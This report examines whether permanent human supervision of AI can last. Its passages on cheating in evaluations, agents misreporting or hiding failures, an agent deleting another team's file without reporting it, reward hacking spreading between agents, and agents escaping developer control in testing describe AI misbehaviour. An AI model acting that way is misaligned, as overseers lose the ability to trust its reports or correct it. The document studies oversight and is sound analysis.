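# Is permanent human supervision of AI a stable endpoint?

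## What would permanent and stable human supervision mean?

Human supervision of artificial intelligence, also called human oversight, means people watching, checking, correcting or stopping what an AI system does. Governments write it into law, companies promise it to their customers, and many researchers treat it as a main safeguard against systems that make mistakes or pursue the wrong goals. These commitments seldom have an end date. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, asked all nations to accept that "humans must always retain control over AI systems" (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

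Whether people could keep such a promise is now a practical question, because AI agents (systems that carry out many steps towards a goal on their own) do a lot of skilled work. *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), reports that by mid-2026 an agent at a Hong Kong financial institution was filling in security questionnaires in 15 minutes, a job that used to take staff more than 100 hours. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI valued its research agents' usage in September 2026 at roughly twice what it paid its human researchers, excluding shares. Burnham's office said in November that AI development may soon involve few people or none.

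### Why people check a learned system from outside

A traditional payroll program follows rules that a programmer wrote. If it underpays someone, another programmer can find the faulty line of code and change it. Most of today's AI systems are learned systems, which means that their behaviour comes from training on data or rewards, and no one can read it off a list of rules. datos.gob.es (2026), the Spanish government's open-data portal, describes one common training method, in which people compare pairs of the system's answers and mark the better one. Developers train a second model on those marks, then use it to tune the main system towards answers that people prefer. No one writes down what the system will do in each case, such as when it receives an invoice in Portuguese from a supplier that has just changed its name.

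So developers have to look at behaviour. They can test a system before release, but Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that developers build agents to be flexible, and nobody can list in advance every sequence of actions they might take or every way they might fail. Reading the finished output also misses some errors. Supervisors can't rely on asking the agent either, because agents sometimes give misleading accounts of why they acted or file reports that conceal a failure. For these reasons, Mitchell and her co-authors want people to assess an agent while it runs.

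Classical safety engineering is of limited help here because its methods give yes-or-no verdicts. Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, note that such verdicts don't suit a system that samples its outputs from a probability distribution. Such a system may process the same invoice correctly on Monday and wrongly on Tuesday.

### In, on and over the loop

A building firm that receives a few thousand invoices a month might use an agent to pay them. The agent reads each invoice, matches it to an order and sends the bank transfer. The "loop" is this cycle of reading, deciding and acting.

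With a person *in the loop*, the agent prepares each payment, and a clerk must review and approve it before any money moves.

With a person *on the loop*, the agent pays by itself, even if the clerk is at lunch. She watches a dashboard and steps in on exceptions, such as an amount ten times the usual or an unfamiliar bank account.

When a person is *over the loop*, the finance director decides which suppliers the agent may pay and up to what amount, reads the monthly totals, has an auditor check a sample of payments, and can change the limits or retire the agent. The agent sends each payment without anyone reviewing it first.

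*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes a human "in" the loop from a human "on" the loop by what happens when the person does nothing. If a payment needs a clerk's approval, she is in the loop, and her absence holds up the supplier's money. If the payment goes out after ten minutes unless she objects, she is on the loop, and her absence lets a wrong payment through. An influential older scale of automation ranks these arrangements as neighbouring levels, five and six, which makes the difference look like only a small increase in automation.

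"Over the loop" has a less settled meaning. Baum and Laux treat limits set in advance and periodic review after the fact as forms of "on the loop", and they note that neither can change the individual decision. In their example, a car's emergency braking happens too fast for anyone to intervene, but a person can still adjust the thresholds that trigger it. The Spanish portal uses "human in command" for much the same role. The *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework*, which Singapore's data protection commission (PDPC) published in 2020, uses "over the loop" and "on the loop" as synonyms. Because usage varies, the invoice example is a safer guide than the labels.

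Real deployments come close to it. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company among IMDA's case studies, uses an agent for its monthly payroll. The human resources director supervises the agent from over the loop by issuing a digital credential before each run. The credential fixes which employee records the agent may use, the caps on expense claims and the maximum for the whole bank transfer. Hardware blocks and logs any action outside those limits.

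Many organisations mix forms of supervision according to what is at stake. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) examines a public collection of working routines for coding agents and reports that 36 percent include human approval, concentrated around actions that are destructive, financial or external, or that touch a live system. A commentator on Singapore Law Watch gives the example of an assistant that may spend $20 on stationery without asking, but whose owner would probably want to be asked before it spent $20,000.

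How demanding permanent supervision would be depends largely on whether being "over the loop" counts. The ride-hailing company Grab makes more than 5,000 trip allocations a minute, and the PDPC lists it as a case with no human in the loop. No workforce could approve allocations at that rate, but Grab's staff keep reviewing how the model performs, so they are over the loop by the definitions above. Supervising permanently through limits and reviews is far easier, at least on paper, than permanently approving each action.

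### Effective and nominal supervision

Suppose a thief writes to the building firm, posing as its cement supplier, and gives a new bank account number. The agent accepts the change and prepares the month's payment. The approval screen correctly shows the supplier's name, the amount and the matching order, but it leaves out the account number. The clerk checks everything on the screen and signs. The log now records her approval of a payment to the thief, although the screen looked the same as it would have for a genuine invoice.

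Her supervision was *nominal*, meaning it existed on paper but could not have changed the outcome. Without her, the same money would have gone to the same thief. Supervision is *effective* when it changes the outcome for the better in cases where the system errs. The change must be for the better because a clerk who refuses good payments at random also changes outcomes.

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) similarly judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. They hold that an overseer needs both the understanding to see that something is wrong and the control to do something about it. They call an arrangement that gives people the responsibility without the means an illusion of human control. The clerk, who could refuse, lacked the information to see the problem, while an auditor who spots the theft three weeks later is too late to stop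 the money from leaving.

A person's position doesn't determine whether the supervision works. Baum and Laux argue that someone who must click "approve" on every decision, and does so without judging, is not an overseer, and that a well-prepared person on the loop may give better protection. In the case of the cement payment, an analyst on the loop who got an alert whenever a supplier's account changed, and then phoned the supplier, would have stopped the theft that the clerk at the gate let through.

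Nominal supervision is hard to recognise from outside. IMDA suggests that firms track how often reviewers reject or modify an agent's actions and how long they take to respond, since few rejections and quick responses may be signs of rubber-stamping. They may also be signs of a good agent, because a reviewer who refuses one payment in a thousand could be inattentive or could be seeing an agent that is wrong only that often. The firm would learn more by adding some false invoices and counting how many the reviewer stops.

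### When an arrangement is stable

A *stable endpoint* is an arrangement that, once reached, continues without undermining the conditions it depends on or rewarding those who abandon it. A parliament can declare any rule permanent, but whether the rule lasts depends on how it affects the people and firms that live under it. For example, a fishery's catch limit can last for generations if fish stocks recover under it and patrols catch most cheats. If every crew does better by landing more than its share, the limit lasts only while someone keeps enforcing it against the crews' interests.

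This report divides the question of AI supervision into three conditions. The division is a way to organize the question and is not established in law or in the research literature.

- *Competence*: supervisors can tell good behaviour from bad.
- *Upkeep*: supervising does not wear out the supervisors' attention and skill.
- *Incentive*: nobody who is able to drop supervision gains by dropping it.

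Each of them can fail while the other two hold, and the building firm can supply the cases.

Suppose the firm widens the agent's job to include choosing financing contracts with suppliers. Each contract runs to a hundred pages, and its value depends on interest rates several years out. The clerk is rested and in practice, and a well-enforced law requires every firm to keep a human signature, so no competitor gains by doing without one. She still lacks the competence to supervise, because she cannot tell a good contract from a bad one. IMDA gives a real example of this problem: people who have agents write software for them may lack the engineering knowledge to review it. Researchers hope to close such gaps with *scalable oversight*, which uses AI to help people judge work they could not judge alone.

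In another version of the case, the law still applies, the agent handles ordinary invoices again, and the reviewer has twenty years' experience in accounts and can spot a forgery at a glance. The agent makes two errors a year. By autumn the reviewer is approving hundreds of payments a day without reading them, a decline in scrutiny that Mitchell and colleagues discuss as approval fatigue. After a few years, the work itself has also eroded the reviewer's skill at tracing doubtful payments. Mitchell and colleagues summarize the general point as "oversight degrades the overseer" and trace it to Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation", in which the more a machine does, the less ready its operator is to step in.

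The incentive condition can fail even when the supervisor is excellent. Suppose a firm rotates its reviewers and keeps them in practice, and they catch errors worth $20,000 a year but are paid $50,000. A competitor that lets its agent make payments without review saves the $30,000 difference and also collects early-payment discounts. The firm's board therefore has a financial reason to end the supervision. Better agents strengthen that reason because they leave fewer errors to catch, which reduces the savings from supervision. datos.gob.es calls it the central paradox of human oversight that as systems improve, partly thanks to oversight, the pressure to cut human intervention grows.

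The conditions overlap somewhat, since a failure of upkeep eventually leaves a supervisor unable to tell good from bad. They are still worth separating because their remedies differ. Rotation and practice may restore a tired expert, but they will not teach a clerk to value a hundred-page contract. Neither restoring the expert nor teaching the clerk would offset the competitor's lower costs.

### Needed now, needed always, owed always

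The 2025 Axios article *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* summarized technology leaders' assurances as a statement that there "will — and must — always" be humans in the loop. The phrase combines a prediction ("will") with a duty ("must"). In public debate, people often support both with a third claim, about the present, but each of the three needs different evidence.

There is strong evidence that current AI systems need supervision. Faisal quotes a letter to Burnham of 29 November 2026 in which the AI Security Institute (2026), the British government's research body for the risks of advanced AI, wrote that there are "no known methods" for making sure a model consistently acts as its developers intend. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) also reports the institute's judgement that current safety methods have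 "significant limitations".

The letter cannot support the forecast that AI will *always* need supervision, because a method unknown in 2026 may be found in 2030. The forecast would need a reason why no future system could earn enough trust to operate unsupervised, or why no one could ever verify that it had. Axios suggests that the promise of humans in the loop could prove temporary as the gap between human and machine intelligence narrows.

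The claim that people *ought* always to supervise AI is moral and political. Someone may hold that no machine should send a person to prison, however accurate it is, because those who punish must answer to those they punish. Better machines would not refute that view. Burnham's principle is a claim of this kind, though the warnings around it concern what today's developers can guarantee.

The duty need not cover everything, either. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told an audience in 2024 that he had never heard anyone argue that AI should decide on a nuclear launch, or that it should not be used to intercept incoming missiles when there is no time to ask a person. He placed the hard cases in between, such as a plane on its way to bomb South Korea when there is too little time for a human to decide. Even a sound duty to supervise doesn't show that people can keep doing it well. The building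 firm may owe its suppliers a competent clerk and still, after some years, have one who signs whatever comes up on the screen.

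## Why do some hold that AI will always need human supervisors?

Some people expect AI to need human supervisors permanently because they think learned systems will always fail unpredictably. Others point out that even a dependable machine needs someone to tell it what to do. Arvind Narayanan, who leads a research team at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will not far surpass the people who use it, so people can stay in charge. Others hold that people have a right to decide matters that affect them, even where a machine would decide better.

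### Learned systems fail in unexpected ways

Epic, an American supplier of hospital software, built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of the cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in validation it could rely on a diagnosis the doctor had already made. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, cites this as an example of an error that is hard to catch in a complex model.

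The reliability argument generalises from such cases. It depends on the assumptions that no test before release can cover every situation a learned system will meet, that some of the resulting failures do serious harm, and that a person watching the system would catch enough of them to make supervision worthwhile. The case for *permanent* supervision also requires that learned systems never become dependable enough to run unsupervised.

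Narayanan's team has tried to measure how dependable AI systems are becoming. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, his July keynote to a machine-learning conference in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) explained that the team grouped ten to twelve measures of reliability under four headings.

*Consistency* is whether an agent succeeds at the same tasks every time. An invoice agent with 70 percent accuracy might get every domestic invoice right and every foreign one wrong, in which case the building firm can give it only the domestic ones. Or it might fail at random on three invoices in ten, and then the firm can't leave it alone with any of them. None of the agent benchmarks the team examined distinguished between these two cases. *Robustness* is whether the agent still works when its surroundings change slightly, such as when a supplier adopts a new invoice layout. *Calibration* is whether the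 agent can tell from its own record if it did the job correctly. *Operational safety* concerns what happens after a failure. The firm may recover a payment to the wrong supplier, but perhaps not a deleted database.

The team ran two benchmarks on models that three leading AI companies had released over about 24 months. Accuracy rose sharply in that period, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Kapoor, Narayanan and their co-authors had already urged developers in February to measure the two separately (Berkman Klein Center, 2026). Narayanan concludes that for now an agent can do any two of three things, but not all three: handle many kinds of task, do high-stakes work, and run without people.

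That is a strong reason to supervise current agents, but their reliability is improving, if slowly. A reliability score of 80 percent that gained five to ten points every two years would reach 100 in four to eight years. The last few points are usually the hardest, so it could take much longer. Still, Narayanan reports no ceiling and hopes reliability will keep improving and make automation easier.

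Cheating is harder to notice than an ordinary mistake because the work looks finished. Britain's AI Security Institute reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found cheating in all of its capability evaluations. The security company Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which went online in December 2026, records how often each model's agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

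OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs. Among Google's models, Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 percent and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 percent, and Faisal gives 62.8 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. If even the lowest of these rates carried over to the building firm, an agent handling 3,000 invoices a month would cheat on 24 of them. But the highest rate among Google's models is almost eight times the lowest, so how often a system cheats seems to depend a good deal on how its developers build it, and they may learn to build it better.

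A low rate of cheating by a single agent also doesn't reliably predict how a team of agents will behave. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, using six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat. When the shared record marked the teammate's cheat as accepted, 94 percent also cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected it, 34 percent still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others.

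An agent could therefore pass a firm's honesty tests and still cheat within a week of starting work with other agents. This is the best evidence for the premise that testing beforehand misses things. It also suggests that a supervisor has to do more than catch errors, because in these experiments a cheat could spread even after someone had caught it. A supervisor of many agents would have to check what each one produces and also control what they see of each other's work.

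### Someone has to say what is wanted

Suppose the building firm has told its agent to pay suppliers on time, and one month there isn't enough money to pay them all. The agent could favour the supplier who has waited longest, the one who supplies the most cement, or the small joinery business that will close without the money. The instruction doesn't settle which to choose, and a more reliable agent would face the same problem, because the firm has never decided who should get priority when money is short.

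The specification argument rests on the premises that instructions always leave gaps like this and that the people whose aims the system serves are the authority on how to fill them.

Developers are working on the gaps that instructions leave. When OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave, it wrote that models need to understand people's intentions and values as well as their instructions. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026) applies this to situations that instructions do not address, where the model should use good judgment and stay faithful to human intent and oversight. An agent trained this way might notice that the finance director has always protected small suppliers, and rightly pay the joiner first without asking her.

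The argument is weaker than it looks when people have settled preferences, because a capable system can learn them. It is more convincing when they haven't decided what they want. For example, the director may never have considered whether she would risk the cement contract to save the joiner. An agent can predict her choice, but the prediction doesn't commit her to it, and she may well choose differently after seeing the figures.

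Much work also has no automatic test of success. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor compare two legal tasks. Sorting requests by area of law has clear right answers, so anyone can score a system on it, but preparing a court filing has no single right answer, and reasonable lawyers disagree about strategy. They argue that automating tasks of the second kind would change the profession most. Narayanan adds that AI remains much better at work that a machine can check, such as making a program run faster, and he expects people to spend more time evaluating what AI produces.

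It doesn't follow that the evaluator must be a person. An AI reviewer can also compare two filings, and if good lawyers disagree about them, a human reviewer's verdict isn't a reliable standard. The better reason to keep a person there is that the filing serves a client, who may prefer a quick settlement to a likely win in three years. This reason, which again concerns whose aims the work serves, justifies only limited supervision. The client has to say what she wants and check whether she is getting it, and she can do both from over the loop, without reading every paragraph before it goes to court.

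Narayanan warns that if AI systems took over peer review, in which scientists judge each other's papers, researchers would in effect give those systems control over the direction of research. He would rather automate the mundane parts and leave people more time for judgment.

### People who use AI may keep up with it

The *capability gap* is how far a system exceeds its supervisor at the task she is supervising. If it grows without limit, it is hard to see how she could go on telling good work from bad. Narayanan and Kapoor think that it won't, for reasons that Narayanan set out in his keynote:

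1. In most tasks, people's learning and tools limit their performance more than their biology does. Someone from the ancient world would think modern people superintelligent, although their brains are no better.
2. AI is one of those tools, so better AI also makes the people who use it more able.
3. In a surprising number of tasks, the world sets a limit that people have nearly reached. Because weather is chaotic, no intelligence could forecast it precisely a year ahead.

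They therefore care about how AI working alone compares with people working with AI. Narayanan thinks people who work with AI can continue to outperform AI alone, and calls the result "co-superintelligence".

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, and people's jobs to shift towards controlling it during that time. Factory owners gained little when they first replaced steam engines with electric motors. The large gains came about 40 years later, after they had rebuilt factories around the production line and changed how they hired and trained workers. Software is Narayanan and Kapoor's early example of jobs shifting. Narayanan estimates that coding and debugging made up perhaps a third of the work. AI is reducing that third, but not the work of deciding what to build or of understanding a program well enough to take responsibility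 for it. He compares the engineer of the future to a crane operator, who controls the machine that does the lifting.

The second step is the weak point. A better tool helps its user only if she still contributes something, as a crane operator does when she sees the load heading for a wall. Someone who uses AI to judge a contract she cannot follow may be adding little more than her signature. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on the forum GreaterWrong, rejects the underlying view of AI. It calls it "deeply wrong" to see AI as merely a new tool that people can control without technical breakthroughs, but allows that Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be correct.

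The two of them also do not promise that human control will be permanent. Their 2025 essay describes a world with far more advanced AI than today's. Of what comes after that, they write, "We do not know." In the keynote, Narayanan granted that staying in control might become impossible "in some distant future". If every step of their argument is sound, it supports human control for a few decades.

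### Control without approving every action

Narayanan and Kapoor reject requiring a person to approve every action, as when a clerk approves each payment. They expect that person either to start approving actions without checking them or to slow the system so much that a less supervised competitor wins. They also don't want to rely on alignment alone, meaning on training a system to have the right goals and then trusting it.

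They defend measures that lie in between, most of which engineers and security specialists already use. The building firm already has *limited permissions* (the list of approved suppliers), *monitoring* (the dashboard) and *audits* (the sample of past payments). It could add a *fail-safe* that stops all transfers if the day's total passes a set amount. Stock exchanges adopted similar automatic halts to trading, called circuit breakers, after the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden collapse in American share prices in which automated trading probably played a part.

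Most of these measures put people on or over the loop, and some work with nobody present. This makes the position easier to defend against complaints about human speed and attention, because a spending cap doesn't depend on anyone staying alert. The position is also narrower than the claim that a human must always be in the loop, since thousands of actions go through without anyone looking at them.

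### How the 2025 predictions have fared

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly teams of them, either at forecasting political events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Both predictions follow from the idea that the world limits how well anyone can do these tasks and that people have nearly reached that limit, so both are fair tests of the idea.

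Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compares professional forecasters with AI bots. The professionals won the rounds up to spring 2025, when Narayanan and Kapoor published their essay. Those results are the starting point for the prediction but can't confirm it, because it concerns systems far more capable than the bots of that time.

Even a tie in a later round would settle little. It would fit their theory, in which both sides approach the same ceiling and stop, but it would fit equally well if the bots were on their way to overtaking people. If the bots led clearly over several rounds, the claim that people were already near the limit would have failed in an area its authors chose.

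There is already some evidence against them on persuasion. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues (2025) had people take an online quiz that paid them for correct answers. A persuader, either a person earning a bonus for success or the AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, argued for a particular answer. The model was more persuasive, even when it argued for wrong answers. The quiz takers it misled earned less, so they had in a small way acted against their own interests. But the human persuaders had no professional training, and giving up part of a quiz bonus is much less serious than giving up one's savings. The experiment counts against the prediction but doesn't settle it, and the model it tested is now several generations old.

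In the summer of 2026, agents at OpenAI and Anthropic slipped out of their developers' control during testing. These incidents also led Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) to revise parts of their view. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, they write that they had paid too little attention to dangers that arise while companies develop and test a model, before its release. They had also been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. And they had underplayed how uneven AI progress is across fields, so they underestimated how fast it could advance in a field such as cybersecurity.

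They think their broader expectation of gradual change held up. The public learned of the agents' misbehaviour, and reacted fiercely, while the agents were still bad at hiding their traces and far from able to do serious harm. On this view, society gets warnings before catastrophes. They are "cautiously optimistic" that control can keep pace with capability.

That optimism is now conditional. In 2025 they wrote that people could stay in control of AI without drastic policy interventions or technical breakthroughs. In 2026 they write that known methods would have prevented the most prominent of the incidents, but that controlling more capable agents is not a solved problem and will need adequate investment. They ask for research into better methods, usable tools, changes inside companies to make sure staff adopt those tools, and laws that make companies liable for what their agents do. This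 kind of control lasts only as long as someone funds it. They still expect firms to have commercial reasons to keep AI under control, but the firms that neglected basic precautions are some evidence against this.

### People should decide what affects them

A person can believe that a machine decides better than any human and still deny that it should decide. The political philosopher David Estlund made this point about human experts in *Democratic Authority* (2008): "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Estlund accepts that some people know better than others how to govern, but denies that this gives them a right to rule. People can reasonably disagree about who the experts are, and he thinks authority over them must rest on grounds they could accept.

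John Danaher applied Estlund's reasoning to computers in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016). He argues that a government's decisions, even good ones, lose legitimacy when they rely on algorithms whose workings citizens can neither follow nor take part in.

The two main premises of the legitimacy argument are that some decisions need a justification the people affected could accept, and that being right is not enough. Neither premise depends on a machine's error rate. Narayanan makes a related claim about business. He calls a future in which AI systems own companies and hire and fire people "already dystopian", even if those systems have the right goals, because of what it would do to human dignity and democratic government.

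Microsoft made the priority of humans over AI central to its draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, released in September 2026. The 37-page document is to guide the company's models from 2027 (Revell, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, 2026). It would require them never to resist correction or shutdown, to communicate in ways that people can understand, and to treat any breach of the code as a failure (BNN Bloomberg, *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control*, 2026). Its stated premise is the moral claim that "people matter more than AI". The blogger Manton Reece (2026), who quoted this line approvingly while still reading the document, takes it as a rejection of the idea that AI could ever be humanity's peer.

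The premise depends partly on what AI systems are. Microsoft says its AI is "not conscious" and rejects the idea that models might have rights or deserve welfare. BNN Bloomberg contrasts this with Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, in which the company says it is "deeply uncertain" whether Claude can develop sentience or moral status. If a future system did have interests of its own, the principle that those affected should decide would no longer favour people alone.

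There is a more immediate gap between the code and the argument, because a model that never resists shutdown obeys whoever can shut it down. If an insurance company uses such a model to deny claims, the company is fully in control, but a patient whose claim it denies has no more say than before. Estlund's question about who made the expert boss applies to the insurer as much as to the machine. Human control of AI may be necessary for legitimate decisions, but it doesn't guarantee them.

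Defenders of automation can also reply that people may delegate decisions. Legislatures let central banks set interest rates, though few citizens could check the reasoning. Most people accept this because elected politicians wrote the bank's mandate and can rewrite it. A parliament might similarly authorise an AI system to allocate hospital beds while keeping the power to change its instructions or withdraw it. Danaher's worry about comprehension applies to this reply, because the power to withdraw a system is of little use to citizens who cannot tell whether it is serving them. He also doubts that people could successfully resist such systems or adapt to them without sacrificing other things they value in public decisions.

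### What would remain if the system never erred

If a system did exactly what its users meant in all conditions, no matter who or what it interacted with, the reliability argument would no longer apply. Someone would still have to establish that the system was this reliable, which is a serious problem, since Epic's tool also looked good in validation. But that requires inspectors to certify the system and recheck it now and then, rather than a clerk to check every payment.

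Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about the capability gap gives a reason to think that people *can* go on supervising AI, but not that they must. If AI made no errors, the argument would still hold, but it would lose most of its point because supervisors would have no errors to catch.

Even if AI were perfectly reliable, the specification argument would still fully apply wherever people have not yet decided what they want. A flawless agent could not discover the building firm's policy on struggling suppliers if the firm had none. The legitimacy argument would also still apply, and it might become more pressing, because people would have fewer practical reasons to keep decisions in human hands and would be more tempted to hand them to AI.

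These two arguments imply different amounts of human work. The finance director could set the priorities among her suppliers in an afternoon and revisit them every quarter. A defendant facing prison may have a claim to a judge who reads the file, hears the case and could decide against the system's recommendation. A judge who signs whatever sentence the system recommends has not judged the case.

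## Can people keep watching a system that rarely fails?

A judge with a few dozen cases a month can read every file, but the building firm's clerk approves hundreds of payments a day. Nearly all of them are correct, so she rarely needs to intervene. Psychologists and engineers have studied people in her position for decades, mostly in control rooms and cockpits, and have repeatedly found that people notice a smaller share of failures as failures become rarer.

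### The operator in the control room

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, examined industrial plants that ran on automatic controls. Designers usually left a human operator in the control room to watch for abnormal conditions and take over if necessary. Bainbridge, a psychologist, thought people cannot keep watch this way. She cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened.

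An alarm can replace constant watching, but then someone has to notice if the alarm breaks. An operator whose controls have run acceptably for a long time won't check them effectively. Managers sometimes tried to keep operators attentive by making them log the readings, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The clerk can likewise click "approve" without noticing the amount.

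Automatic controls can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If a valve slowly clogs, the controls open it wider, and the display looks normal until the valve is fully open. The operator, who is out of practice and hasn't followed the fault as it developed, then has to act quickly. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously".

These problems have persisted through several generations of equipment. Strauch (2017), who had worked at the US National Transportation Safety Board, reviewed them in an article that borrowed Bainbridge's title. He found them still unresolved after three and a half decades of research and many accident investigations.

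### Why people miss rare failures

As the invoice agent improves, the clerk has less to respond to on her screen, and her attention wanders more. She also learns that the payments are usually fine. In an interview for *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), a regular AI user described this change: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

A warning sign is also less likely to indicate a real failure when failures are rare. Suppose a slightly blurred logo appears on 80 percent of bad invoices and 5 percent of good ones. If one invoice in ten is bad, an invoice with a blurred logo has a 64 percent chance of being bad, and the clerk should phone the supplier. If one in a thousand is bad, the chance is less than 2 percent, and she would make more than 60 needless calls for every bad invoice she found. A sensible clerk would soon stop calling, even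 if she noticed every blur.

Signal detection theory, a standard mathematical account of such judgements, separates a reviewer's *sensitivity* (how well she can tell a bad invoice from a good one) from her *criterion* (how much evidence she wants before she objects). Training or a clearer screen may improve her sensitivity. But when errors are rare, even an expert has reason to demand more evidence before objecting, and will miss a larger share of them as a result. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), which looks for a similar pattern in language models, summarises research showing that people's detection declines as the signal becomes rarer and as the watch gets longer.

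Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed in 2005 that people searching images for a target miss a larger share of targets when few images contain one. In 1993, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had people do several simulated flight tasks at once while an automatic system handled another. The participants caught fewer of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied, which suggests that consistent reliability makes people less vigilant. In other flight simulations, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and their colleagues documented *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence shows that it is wrong. In 2014, Linda Onnasch and colleagues pooled experiments on automation and found that more automation tended to improve routine performance but worsen people's performance when the automation failed.

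A more reliable system can leave a firm better off even if people watch it less carefully. Suppose a clerk checks 3,000 invoices a month and 10 percent contain errors. If she catches 80 percent of the errors, she misses 60. If the error rate falls to 0.1 percent, there are only three errors, so the firm is better off even if she misses them all. She now catches at most three errors a month, down from 240. The firm should worry about her inattention mainly if one of those three errors could be ruinous, or if a thief is trying to cause one.

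Sometimes, though, effort falls so far that better AI does lead to worse results. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* describes an experiment in which Fabrizio Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés and gave some of them AI recommendations. Recruiters with the higher-quality AI judged the applications less accurately than those with the lower-quality AI, who spent more time on the résumés and were less likely to accept the recommended candidate automatically. Experienced recruiters accounted for most of the effect.

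However, people who check an AI's work less carefully do not necessarily defer to it. In an online fact-checking experiment reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026), participants put in less effort when the AI was confident, but they also gave its predictions too little weight, largely because they overrated their own judgement.

### What it takes to pay for attention

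A clerk might also stop checking because it is no longer worth the effort. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School call the resulting problem the human-AI contracting paradox. As the school's magazine, Knowledge at Wharton, summarises it, the more reliable the AI, the more a firm must pay people to oversee it properly.

Suppose checking an invoice costs the clerk $1 worth of effort and catches 80 percent of errors, and the firm pays her a bonus for each error she catches. If the agent makes an error with probability *p*, each check has a probability of 0.8*p* of earning the bonus. Checking is worth her while only if

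bonus ≥ $1 / (0.8 × *p*).

The minimum bonus is $12.50 when the error rate is 10 percent and $1,250 when it is 0.1 percent.

The clerk would earn the larger bonus only once in 1,250 invoices, so the firm would still pay an average of $1 per invoice. The scheme becomes far more expensive if the firm can see only whether the final payment was right and must base the bonus on that. A clerk who never checks would then collect the bonus on 99.9 percent of invoices. Because checking raises her chance of being paid by only 0.8*p, the bonus must again be at least $1,250, but the firm now owes it on almost every invoice. At a 10 percent error rate, the same scheme would have cost about $12.25 per invoice.

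*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves a general form of this result, with Bastani and Cachon's as a special case. If workers earn a fixed amount for each additional correct output, and care only about their average earnings and effort, then expected pay must grow at least as fast as 1/*p*, where *p* is the error rate. Under any scheme that rewards accuracy alone, including spot checks, bonuses for overall accuracy and comparisons between reviewers, the pay needed to keep people checking rises without limit as errors disappear. For these more complicated schemes, however, the proven minimum grows much more slowly, with the logarithm of 1/*p*, which only triples when the error rate falls from 10 percent to 0.1 percent.

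The proof assumes that the firm cannot fine the clerk and that only money and ease motivate her. A clerk who takes pride in her work, or who dreads explaining a theft to the director, has other reasons to check. According to Knowledge at Wharton, though, professional norms alone are unlikely to sustain attention when the AI rarely fails. Cachon has suggested making inspection quicker or easier, according to Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*. That would help, since halving the effort of a check halves the bonus it requires. But errors in the invoice example became a hundred times rarer, and redesigning the screen is unlikely to make checking a hundred times easier.

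According to Knowledge at Wharton, a rational firm might respond by limiting or delaying its use of advanced AI, relying entirely on the AI and accepting occasional failures, or choosing a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. People do not keep supervising the most reliable system available in any of these cases.

To solve this, Yin and colleagues propose planting errors and paying the clerk to catch them. If one invoice in 20 contains a planted error, a bonus of $25 for each one caught is enough to make checking worthwhile, even if the agent never errs. On average, that again costs $1 per invoice. The clerk can't tell which invoices are tests without checking them, so she has a reason to check them all. Yin and colleagues have shown this mathematically and with simulated workers, but they have not tested it on people.

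Bainbridge advised against a similar idea, artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because she thought the operator would stop trusting the computer. She cited a study in which a computer aid made overall performance worse, because the operator made the decisions anyway and checking the computer was extra work. Her objection is weaker if the clerk knows that the firm plants the errors and removes them before any money moves. The planted errors also need to resemble real ones. The firm can reuse last year's forged invoices, but it can't copy a kind of failure that nobody has seen yet, and learned systems are prone to such failures.

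### Approving what agents do

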